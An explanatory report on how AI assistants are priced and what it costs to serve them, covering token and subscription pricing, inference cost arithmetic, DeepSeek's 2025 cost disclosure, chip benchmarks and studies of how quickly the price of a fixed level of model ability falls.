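# What AI assistants charge, what they cost to run, and whether low prices can last

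## How AI assistants are priced and what a price must cover

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks on a computer at a person's request. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. This learning stage is called training, and running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both use specialised chips in data centres. A company pays for training before a model goes on sale, but it pays for inference with every request.

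Companies charge for AI assistants by the month or by the amount of text. Either price can be higher or lower than the cost of providing the service, and a customer cannot tell which from the price alone.

### Tokens

A model processes and generates text in units called tokens. *Models & Pricing*, the price page of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, defines a token as the smallest unit of text the model recognises, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, an average web page has roughly 2,500 tokens and a long research paper about 125,000.

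The price of a token depends on whether the model reads it (input) or generates it (output). Input tokens include the user's question, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the developer's standing instructions. Output tokens include the answer and the reasoning the model writes out beforehand, which the user may never see. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a single rate for "response and reasoning", so a customer can pay for several pages of output to get a two-line answer.

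Cached input tokens are the cheapest. Each new message in a conversation sends the whole earlier exchange back to the model, and a provider that has stored the results of processing that text can avoid repeating most of the work. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, on most of its models, a tenth of the normal price to read it back, so storing text saves money the first time it is reused.

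Anthropic gives an example bill for an hour of coding with its model Claude Opus 5.5. The 50,000 input tokens cost 20 cents and the 15,000 output tokens cost 30 cents. The hour of running time adds 8 cents, for a total of 58 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the input charge falls to 4.8 cents and the total to 42.8 cents, though the example leaves out the fee for storing them. Output makes up less than a quarter of the tokens in this session but more than half of the bill.

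### Ways of selling

Free users pay no fee, and companies limit what they can use. Claude's free plan excludes Opus and Fable, the two most expensive model lines, according to Anthropic's comparison of plans. Advertising can recover part of the cost. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, OpenAI announced a US test of advertisements in free ChatGPT and in Go, its cheapest paid plan, and promised to keep its more expensive plans ad-free. Paying customers or investors have to cover whatever cost advertising does not.

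A flat monthly plan costs the same however much the subscriber uses it, up to a limit. The common price is $20 a month, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* and Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*. PhoneArena's *Google just shook up its AI plans* puts Google AI Pro at the same level. ChatGPT Go costs $8 a month, according to the October 2026 listing in CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing*. Google lowered the price of its own cheaper plan, AI Plus, in June 2026, according to Gizbot's *Google AI Plus subscription gets major upgrade*.

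Heavy users pay much more. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, and Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists a $100 plan with five times the usage of the $20 plan. Above Max, Anthropic sells Ultra, which costs $200 according to a Japanese log of price changes, oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*. Google's top plan, AI Ultra, comes in $100 and $200 versions, according to TechCabal's *Google's new AI subscription plans explained* (2026). None of these plans offers unlimited use for a flat price. A Max subscriber has one limit for every five hours and another for the week, and both OpenAI and Anthropic sell credits for some kinds of use beyond the allowance, so subscribers pay for that extra use according to how much they use.

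Developers and firms that build the models into their own software buy through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. They normally pay by the token. The list price is the published rate per million tokens, but many customers pay a different rate. Anthropic halves its rates for batches of work that need no immediate answer, and doubles them for a faster version of its best model. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts of 30% for eligible requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% for those that can wait eight. DeepSeek charges double during weekday working hours in Beijing. Such differences make sense for a seller with a fixed stock of chips, because work that can move to a quiet hour uses machines that would otherwise be idle. Some services also have separate fees. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per thousand web searches, on top of the tokens.

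Businesses often buy a mix of seats and metered use. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Business by the seat, one per employee, at $20 to $25 a month for a standard seat and $100 to $125 for one with more usage. It also gives each workspace up to $500 a month in API credits. OpenAI bills metered use inside ChatGPT the same way it bills developers, by multiplying the number of tokens of each type by that type's rate and adding the results. The customer then pays a fixed amount per seat, which grows with headcount, and a variable amount that grows with the work done.

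**US prices at the start of December 2026, in dollars: plans per month, tokens per million at standard speed**

| Company | Consumer plans | Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Token prices as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free 0; Go 8; Plus 20; Pro 100, 200 or 500 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | OpenAI, 21 Nov 2026 |
| | | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | |
| Anthropic | Free 0; Pro 20; Max 100; Ultra 200 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | Anthropic, 25 Nov 2026 |
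| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | |
| | | Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | |
| Google | Free 0; AI Pro about 20; AI Ultra 100 or 200 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | Google Cloud, rate from 1 Dec 2026 |
| | | Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 0.15 | 15.00 | |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | 0.66 | 0.022 | 1.98 | DeepSeek, 8 Sept 2026 |
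| | | DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | 1.32 | 0.044 | 3.96 | |

OpenAI's flagship model, meaning the most capable it has on general sale, matches Anthropic's in price for both fresh input and output. OpenAI charges twice as much for cached input, which matters when an assistant works for hours on the same files, because it rereads a great deal of stored text. Prices vary more within one company than between rivals. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs eighty times as much as its Haiku 5.5, which is cheaper than even DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

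V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which means DeepSeek has published its parameters (the numbers that training produced) and other firms can run it and sell access. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists the rates of one such firm, Doubleword. It charges $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output when the customer wants an immediate answer, the same as DeepSeek's peak price, and half as much when the answer can take up to 24 hours. Doubleword did not have to train V4 Pro. Unless it sells at a loss, its price is a rough upper limit on the cost of serving the model, and no such check exists for a model that only its developer can run.

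### What a task costs the provider

A customer's cost per task is the number of tokens the task uses multiplied by their prices. The provider's cost for the same task has three factors:

*cost per task = tokens per task × chip-seconds per token × dollars per chip-second*

A chip-second is one chip working for one second. Suppose a chip costs $3.60 an hour to own, house and power, or a tenth of a cent per second, and that it handles 1,000 tokens a second across all the requests it is serving together. Each token then takes a thousandth of a chip-second. A task of 20,000 tokens takes 20 chip-seconds and costs 2 cents, which works out at $1 per million tokens. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.)

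The formula treats all tokens alike, but a cached token needs much less chip time than one the model generates. It is therefore more accurate to calculate the costs of input, cached and output tokens separately and then add them.

The three factors change for different reasons. Tokens per task rise when models reason for longer or when people give them longer tasks. Chip-seconds per token depend on the size of the model, the chip and the software that schedules the work. Dollars per chip-second depend on the price of chips and electricity, and on chip utilisation, which is the share of available chip time spent on paid work. Utilisation matters because the owner also pays for idle time.

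Because the factors multiply, a rise in one can offset a fall in another. If better software cut the chip time per token to a tenth while the task grew from 20,000 tokens to 200,000, the task would still cost 2 cents. It could then be true both that the cost of AI had fallen by 90%, measured per token, and that it had not fallen, measured per task.

### Three standards for a price

People can mean different things when they call a price "sustainable." The marginal standard, the least demanding, requires the price to cover the extra cost of one more request. The serving standard requires it to cover everything the company spends on answering requests, including the cost of idle chips and users who pay nothing. The training standard requires revenue to pay for the next model as well. A company that stops training can survive for a time by meeting only the serving standard, but its customers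 can leave as soon as a rival releases something better.

An invented company charges a single price of $5 per million tokens, and its chip time costs $1 per million, as in the example above.

Processing another million tokens adds at most $1 to the provider's costs. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, it adds little more than the cost of electricity. The price therefore exceeds the marginal cost by at least $4 per million tokens.

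Now suppose the chips are busy only half the time. The company pays for the idle time too, so each million tokens it serves costs $2. Suppose also that free users consume as many tokens as paying customers do. The revenue from each million tokens sold must then also cover the cost of a million given away, so the cost per paid million is $4. The price is still $1 above that cost, so it meets the serving standard.

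The next model will cost $300 million to train, and the company sells 100 trillion tokens a year. If one year's sales have to pay for the model, training adds $3 per million tokens and brings the full cost to $7. At a price of $5, the company loses $200 million a year before salaries, even though each sale brings in five times what it adds to costs. It would therefore be defensible to say either that the company makes money on every request or that it loses money on every customer.

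The company could close the gap by raising its price to $7. It could also keep the price the same and sell three times as many tokens, which would lower the training cost to $1 per million and the total to $5, provided free use grew no faster than sales. Halving the chip time per token would also bring the total to $5, by cutting the serving cost from $4 to $2. But if the next model cost $600 million instead of $300 million, neither improvement alone would be enough.

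### The dispute over today's prices

In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* argued that current prices are subsidized and have to rise. It said AI companies are following Uber and Amazon, which won customers with prices subsidized by investors and later charged enough to make a profit. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic took 74% of all venture capital in February 2026, and Microsoft reportedly supplies OpenAI with computing below the market rate. OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to go public, and their new shareholders would want growing profits. May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, told Axios that "they're going to raise prices because they have to."

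The argument is strongest on the training standard. Axios cites a projection that OpenAI would spend $14 billion more than it took in during 2026, and a company cannot do that indefinitely. The article also claims that a lab effectively loses money each time someone sends a complex query. That claim concerns the marginal standard, and company-wide losses cannot establish it, as the invented firm shows. The article's own figure of about +40% for Anthropic's 2025 margin also fits poorly with the claim, although such an average could still include some subscribers and some queries that cost more than they bring in.

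The opposing view is that falling costs will make today's prices profitable without any increase. Better chips and software keep lowering the cost of serving each subscriber, so a company that holds its price at $20 a month will eventually become profitable. Axios also expects AI costs to keep falling, and reports that the price of generating text has already dropped, partly through more efficient inference. But the optimistic view must also assume that subscribers will not use up the savings by asking for longer and harder work, that competition will not force companies to pass all the savings on to customers, and that training costs will not outgrow sales.

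The two sides therefore disagree less about the cost of a token than about how many tokens are used and what other costs must be covered. They can also mean different things by "must rise." Axios concludes that customers' total spending must rise for the companies to become profitable, which is a weaker claim than its headline. Total spending can grow while every listed price falls, if people buy enough additional tokens. A $20 subscription can also become more expensive without a change in its listed price, if the company reduces how much use it includes.

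## Estimating the cost of serving one request

AI companies do not publish what it costs them to answer a question. An outsider can estimate it from the hourly cost of a chip, the number of tokens the chip processes per second, and chip utilisation:

*cost per million tokens = hourly chip cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600 × chip utilisation)*

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Hourly chip costs are fairly easy to find. The number of tokens per second is harder to estimate because it can vary more than tenfold for the same model on the same chip.

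### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A model's parameters sit in the chip's memory, and the chip has to fetch them before it can calculate with them. The model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. The chip works on thousands of prompt tokens together, so it uses each parameter it fetches thousands of times, and the speed of its arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs.

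The next stage, decode, produces the answer. The model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip therefore has to fetch the parameters again for every token, and it does very little arithmetic with them each time. The speed of the memory (its bandwidth) limits how fast decode runs, and most of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle.

Suppose a chip that costs $3.60 an hour, as in the earlier example, can perform 2,000 trillion operations a second and read 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory. These figures are also invented. The chip runs a model with 100 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, or 100 gigabytes in total. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 200 billion operations. The chip can therefore read a prompt at 10,000 tokens a second, which costs 10 cents per million tokens.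 To generate an answer for one user, it must read all 100 gigabytes from memory for every token, which limits it to 40 tokens a second, at a cost of $25 per million.

Comparing two Nvidia chips shows how much memory matters. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same arithmetic capacity, but its memory is larger and faster. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times as many tokens per second on Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Part of that gain may come from the amount of memory rather than its speed, since a chip with more memory can serve more users at once.

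### How hosts get more tokens out of a chip

Hosts batch requests, meaning they generate answers for many users at once, because no host could sell output at a reasonable price serving one user at a time. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to produce the next token of every answer in the batch. With 100 users, the invented chip still makes 40 passes through the model each second, but each pass produces 100 tokens instead of one, so the cost per million tokens falls from $25 to 25 cents.

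The stored state of each conversation limits this saving. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the chip keeps intermediate results for each earlier token, known as the KV cache. Each pass reads the model's parameters once for all users, but it also has to read every user's cache. If each of the 100 conversations has a one-gigabyte cache, a pass reads 200 gigabytes instead of 100. Each user then receives 20 tokens a second instead of 40, and the cost doubles to 50 cents per million tokens. Adding more users lowers the cost by less and less, and it could never fall below 25 cents, because each new token would still require reading a one-gigabyte cache.

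McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, fitted a formula of this kind to timings for Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips:

*time to answer = (ax² + bx + c) + y(d + eB + fBx)*

Here *x* is the number of prompt tokens, *y* the number of answer tokens and *B* the number of requests in the batch. The other letters are constants that depend on the chip. The first bracket is the time to read the prompt, and it contains a squared term because the model compares each prompt token with the others. The second bracket is the time per answer token. Dividing it by *B* gives the chip time per user, *d/B + e + fx*. A large batch makes each user's share of the fixed time *d* negligible, but it doesn't reduce *fx*, which grows with the length of the conversation. The formula fits the timings very closely for batches of up to 64 and prompts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, although coding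 agents now work with far longer text.

Developers have therefore looked for ways to shrink the stored state of long conversations or move it elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro compresses it, making it about 50 times smaller for a text of a million tokens, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). Developers can also keep old state on solid-state drives, which cost less and hold more than the chip's own memory. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on an eight-chip server for eight hours. The server produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per chip-hour with a shared store on drives as it did without one, when 60% of the prompt processing repeated earlier work. WEKA sells such storage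 and had an interest in the result, but the amount of repeated work makes a large gain plausible.

Most large open-weight models also save work by using only some of their parameters for each token. These mixture-of-experts models divide much of the network into "experts" and send each token to a few of them. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, so it needs roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model that uses them all. The saving in memory traffic is smaller. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that different users' tokens need different experts, so a large batch may require the chip to fetch nearly the whole model. The host then needs far more users sharing each fetch to keep the cost per request low. Large hosts therefore place different experts on different chips and send each token to the chips that hold its experts.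 This favours companies with heavy traffic and fast connections between chips, and a small host may not be able to run the same model at the same cost.

Lower numerical precision reduces memory traffic and arithmetic. Storing a parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the data the chip has to fetch, at some risk to accuracy. The 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro would take up 1,600 gigabytes at eight bits and 800 at four. DeepSeek releases the model with the experts in four bits and the parts that relate tokens to one another in eight.

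Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic capacity. A small, fast predictor guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first wrong guess. When memory limits speed, checking three tokens takes little longer than generating one. Shan and colleagues found large gains when each user receives tokens quickly, but worse results at the highest throughputs. Large batches leave the chip little spare arithmetic capacity, and checking wrong guesses wastes it.

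### The price of speed

A host can choose how many requests to put in a batch. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow each user's answer. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, measures this trade-off in a public test called InferenceX. It runs open-weight models on real chips, publishes the recipes and logs, and converts the measured speeds into dollars, according to its *About InferenceX*. The table gives its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. The costs are per million tokens of input and output together, and come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*.

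**Cost of serving DeepSeek V4 Pro, in dollars per million total tokens**

| Output speed for each user | Nvidia B200, $1.73 per chip-hour | Nvidia GB300, $2.31 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 66 tokens per second | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 120 tokens per second | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 173 tokens per second | 0.79 | 0.72 |

On the GB300, making the answer 2.6 times as fast costs about ten times as much, because the system serves fewer users at once. In a similar comparison by SemiAnalysis, a system of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs 5.7 cents per million tokens when it handles about 9,900 requests at once, and 99 cents at a faster setting that handles only 41.

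This helps explain why fast service is priced higher than slow service. Anthropic charges double for faster output, and OpenAI gives discounts to customers who can wait. McDougall and Sankaralingam describe the premium as a charge for the "right to not batch aggressively." For the same reason, a cost per million tokens means little unless the speed is also given.

### DeepSeek's disclosure

Throughput tests use artificial traffic. Figures from real use are rarer, but DeepSeek published some in March 2025. They cover requests to its V3 and R1 models through its website, app and API over the 24 hours from noon on February 27, Beijing time.

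DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. It assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives the daily cost:

*226.75 servers × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072*

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the disclosure, lists the day's traffic as 608 billion input tokens, including 342 billion from the cache, and 168 billion output tokens. The next table multiplies these counts by R1's list prices at the time, taken from Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*.

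**DeepSeek's theoretical revenue for one day**

| Type of token | Billions of tokens | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and the $73 difference comes from rounding the token counts. Subtracting the cost leaves a theoretical profit of $474,955. DeepSeek divided this by the cost and reported a profit margin of 545%. Gross margin, the measure most companies use, divides the same profit by revenue:

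*$474,955 ÷ $87,072 = 545% of cost*

*$474,955 ÷ $562,027 = 85% of revenue*

The two percentages describe the same day. Anyone comparing DeepSeek with another company should use the 85%.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was lower than the theoretical amount because it charged much less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night, and let people use the website and app for free. It did not say how much it collected. If it had collected a third of the theoretical amount, its gross margin would have been 54%. Collecting 15.5% would have covered the assumed rent, but the calculation left out all other costs, including staff and training.

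DeepSeek's margin was also higher because it left out the cost of idle chips. When traffic fell at night, it moved some servers to research and training and did not count those hours as a cost of serving users. A company that rented the 278 servers DeepSeek used at its peak around the clock, with no other use for them, would have paid $106,752 for the day, and its theoretical margin would have been 81% instead of 85%. DeepSeek's average use was 82% of its peak, and a company with sharper peaks would lose more margin.

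The disclosure also lets us calculate input and output costs separately, because DeepSeek used different servers to read prompts and generate answers. A server reading prompts processed about 73,700 tokens a second, including cached ones, and a server generating answers produced about 14,800. At $16 per server-hour, input cost 6 cents per million tokens and output cost 30 cents. Multiplying these costs by the day's traffic gives $87,115, within $50 of DeepSeek's total, so the speeds must be averages that include any unused capacity on the servers in use.

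Output tokens therefore cost DeepSeek five times as much as input tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now also charge five times as much for output as for fresh input, but the match is partly a coincidence, because more than half of DeepSeek's input came from the cache and needed little computation. If cached tokens cost nothing, DeepSeek's fresh input cost about 14 cents per million tokens, and its output cost only about twice that.

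Outsiders soon came close to DeepSeek's speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test of open-source software on 12 rented servers, each with eight H100 chips. Each server generated 22,300 output tokens a second, at a cost of 20 cents per million. This supports DeepSeek's account, because outsiders would have struggled to match its reported figures if its real costs were much higher. The test servers were also about 50% faster than DeepSeek's were on an average day, partly because the test used prompts of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's chips handled an average of 4,989 tokens of stored conversation for each token they generated. A test under constant load can also keep every chip busy, which a company serving real users cannot do.

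### The same estimate with 2026 chips

Recent tests make it possible to repeat the calculation for newer chips and larger models. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* gives both the speed and the cost for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on Nvidia's B300. At 100 tokens a second for each user, one chip processes 4,051 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a B300 at $2.26 an hour. With utilisation set to 1, the formula gives:

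*$2.26 × 1,000,000 ÷ (4,051 × 3,600 × 1) = $0.155 per million tokens*

Morph lists 15 cents. The published cost thus assumes a chip that is always busy, and at half utilisation it would be 31 cents.

Doubleword sells access to the same version of DeepSeek V4 Pro that SemiAnalysis tested, so its price can be compared with the cost of running the model. At 66 tokens a second for each user, the model costs 7 cents per million tokens on a GB300, so a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs about 0.06 cents. The table shows how this changes with less favourable assumptions. In the table, $5.00 is SemiAnalysis' retail rate for renting the chip, and $2.31 is its estimate of the cost to a very large company that owns it.

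**Cost of one request to DeepSeek V4 Pro on a GB300, in cents**

| Assumptions | 66 tokens per second | 120 tokens per second | 173 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.31 an hour, always busy | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| $5.00 an hour, always busy | 0.14 | 0.31 | 1.40 |
| $5.00 an hour, busy half the time | 0.27 | 0.62 | 2.81 |

Doubleword would charge 1.45 cents for an immediate answer to this request, and 0.73 cents for one that can wait up to 24 hours. At 66 or 120 tokens a second, even a host that rents its chips at the retail rate and leaves them idle half the time would cover the cost of the chips, but at 173 tokens a second it would lose money on every request. The table therefore makes it unlikely that hosts sell this model below the cost of the chips at ordinary speeds. It does not prove that Doubleword is profitable, because the company's speed, chips and utilisation are unknown.

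A test with 8,000 fresh input tokens is still a poor model of how people use coding agents. An agent works through a task in many steps and sends the growing record of its work back to the model each time. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built a test from recorded coding sessions in which more than 95% of the input came from the cache. The test keeps the length and timing of each step but replaces the original text. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about 1 cent per million tokens on this traffic, running on a GB300 at 72 tokens a second. That is roughly a seventh of its cost in the simpler test at a similar speed, because the model has already processed most of the tokens and needs little computation to reuse them.

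For the same reason, readers need to check which tokens a cost refers to. If a request has eight input tokens for each output token, 7 cents per million total tokens equals 63 cents per million output tokens. In June 2026, Shan and colleagues reported a cost of 15.6 cents per million output tokens for V4 Pro on a GB300, at 50 tokens a second per user. That figure probably covers only the chips that generate answers, as LMSYS's 20 cents did, and not those that process prompts.

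### Why arithmetic speed is a poor guide

Buyers have long compared AI chips by how many operations they can perform per second. This works well enough for training and for reading prompts, but it ignores memory speed and the connections between chips, which largely determine the cost of generating answers. In *Inference Performance Index*, Li (2026) of the research group Epoch AI proposed a measure that accounts for both. The index rates chips by how much inference they could do on a fixed workload, relative to the GB300.

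The index results differ greatly from the chips' specifications. Nexithon Technologies reports that one GB300 scores about 25 times as high as an H100 for agentic work, although it is only 2.5 times as fast in eight-bit arithmetic. The GB300 also scores about 1.9 times as high as the B300, which uses the same processor. This is because fast links connect the GB300 in groups of 72 chips and the B300 in groups of eight, which matters for a model whose experts are spread over many chips.

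Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) combines the index with data on chip sales. The capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 77% more agentic work than a year earlier. If a unit of computing power had cost the same in both years, the cost of a given amount of agentic work would have fallen by about 43%. The 4.6-fold growth includes the effect of buying more chips, so it does not measure the fall in cost.

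The index models chip performance rather than measuring it, and its results depend on the chosen workload. Other sources give some support to the direction of its finding. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on a GB300 buys 2.3 times as much peak arithmetic as a dollar spent on an H100. NVIDIA says the cost per token for agentic coding is up to ten times lower on a GB300 than on an H200. NVIDIA's figure is a manufacturer's best case, but adjusting a cost measured on older chips only for arithmetic speed would probably overestimate the cost on new ones.

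### Electricity

Chips cost much more than the electricity needed to run them. SemiAnalysis puts the total power needed for one GB300 at 2.12 kilowatts, compared with the 1.4 kilowatts the chip itself can draw. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour of electricity costs 21 cents. That is about 9% of the $2.31 hourly cost of owning the chip, assuming that figure includes power, and 4% of the $5.00 hourly rental rate.

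The same figures give the energy for one request. At 7 cents per million tokens, a GB300 must be processing about 9,200 tokens a second, so the 9,000-token request takes just under one chip-second. That uses about 0.6 watt-hours, which cost 0.006 cents. At 120 tokens a second for each user, the request needs 1.3 watt-hours, because fewer users share the chip. Electricity's share of the cost stays the same, since the owner pays for both the chip and its power by the hour. If the price of electricity doubled, serving a request would cost about 9% more.

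Power can still limit how much a company sells. A data centre has a fixed electricity connection, and a company that cannot get a larger one has to produce more tokens from the same supply. Shan and colleagues therefore also measure tokens per second per megawatt.

### How outside estimates go wrong

Cost estimates based on record throughput come out too low. In a test described by Nexithon Technologies, a system with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips produced about 48,900 tokens a second for 1,536 simultaneous requests. Each user received 32 tokens a second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five simultaneous requests, each user received 161 tokens a second and nearly always waited less than a fifth of a second for the first token, but total output was about 800 tokens a second. Goodput, the number of requests per second that finish within an acceptable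 time, is a better basis for an estimate. It can fall while throughput rises, because an overloaded system keeps producing tokens for people who have already waited too long.

Using retail rental rates for chips can make the estimate too high. These rates include the rental company's profit, and a company that owns its chips or rents tens of thousands of them pays less. For the GB200, SemiAnalysis gives $1.86 an hour for a large owner and $4.00 at retail. Assuming full utilisation makes the estimate too low, so an outsider who also uses the retail rate makes two errors that partly cancel out, and may get close to the true cost by luck.

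The largest uncertainty for the models most people use is the model itself, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many parameters their flagship models have or how many each token uses. The total parameter count alone would not be enough to estimate the cost. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* compares the cost of serving several open-weight models on the same coding traffic at 50 tokens a second per user. On the B300, DeepSeek V4 Pro costs 0.8 cents per million tokens and Kimi K3 costs 10.3 cents. Kimi K3 costs about 13 times as much to serve with less than twice as many parameters, so model design and software quality must account for much of the difference. An estimate for Claude or GPT based on either model could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

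Estimates also go out of date quickly. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, AMD's MI355X chip could run it at only one or two tokens a second for each user. Within about a month, AMD's engineers had increased its throughput more than a hundredfold, mostly by replacing makeshift code, according to Shan and colleagues. Nvidia's B200 ran the model well from the start, but software improvements still raised its throughput by about 70% in six weeks. The B200's hardware and power consumption did not change, so its cost per token fell by about 40%.

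## Measuring how fast a given level of ability gets cheaper

Better software can cut the cost of serving an existing model, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. Over longer periods, much of the saving comes from new models that do an older model's work for less. Outsiders cannot calculate what each new model costs OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to serve, so researchers instead compare what a buyer had to pay for the same level of ability at different dates.

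### Following the cheapest model

The usual method starts with a test and a score. At each date, the researcher finds the cheapest model on sale that reaches the score. Its price is the fixed-ability price. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of that price:

*log(price) = a − b × years*

The price falls by a factor of *e^b* each year. A 10-fold fall is a 90% cut, and a 100-fold fall is a 99% cut.

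In March 2025, Adamczewski applied this method to six benchmarks for Epoch AI in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. One of them was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The table shows the price of matching that score over time, using Epoch AI's data.

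**Cheapest model scoring at least 33% on GPQA Diamond**

| Model | Date | Score | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | 37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | 15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | 6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | 0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | 0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months. The first and last prices alone give a rate of 27-fold a year, while the line fitted through all six gives 40-fold. Neither rate describes a typical month, because the price fell 46-fold between late February and early May 2024 and then hardly moved for seven months.

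Other thresholds gave very different rates. Matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, became 9 times cheaper each year, while matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond became about 900 times cheaper each year. The second rate is fitted to four models released within seven months, and the last of them, Phi 4, cost about an eighteenth as much as the one before it. Without Phi 4, the fitted rate would have been about 30-fold a year. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest price drops were all recent and might not last.

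### The price of a token and the cost of a test

Adamczewski compared prices per token, which is fair only if the models use similar numbers of tokens. Models that reason at length use far more, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use.

The error can also run the other way. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Token use fell almost ninefold but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much. Someone comparing only their token prices would have wrongly concluded that this level of ability had become more expensive.

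Later studies have therefore mostly measured the cost of running the whole test, which is closer to what a customer pays per task.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected old prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied them by Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model had used on three tests: GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs faults in real software. They then fitted one equation to each test:

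*log(cost of test) = β₀ + β₁ × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × years*

The middle term accounts for the extra cost of a higher score, and β₂ measures how fast the cost changes at a fixed score. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. At a given score, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on AIME and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

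These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval runs from 2.4- to 11.5-fold for GPQA Diamond and from 5.3- to 25.9-fold for AIME. For SWE-bench Verified, which most resembles paid work, only 13 observations qualified, so the interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half. The equation also assumes that cost falls at the same rate at every score, but when Gundlach and colleagues divided the GPQA Diamond results into bands, cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

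Costs fell faster on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks for which a model writes code and revises it after feedback. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, which is about a 64-fold drop per year. This estimate depends heavily on how the analyst fits the line. Reasonable fits to the same data give halving times between 1.7 and 2.4 months, or drops of roughly 150-fold to 33-fold per year.

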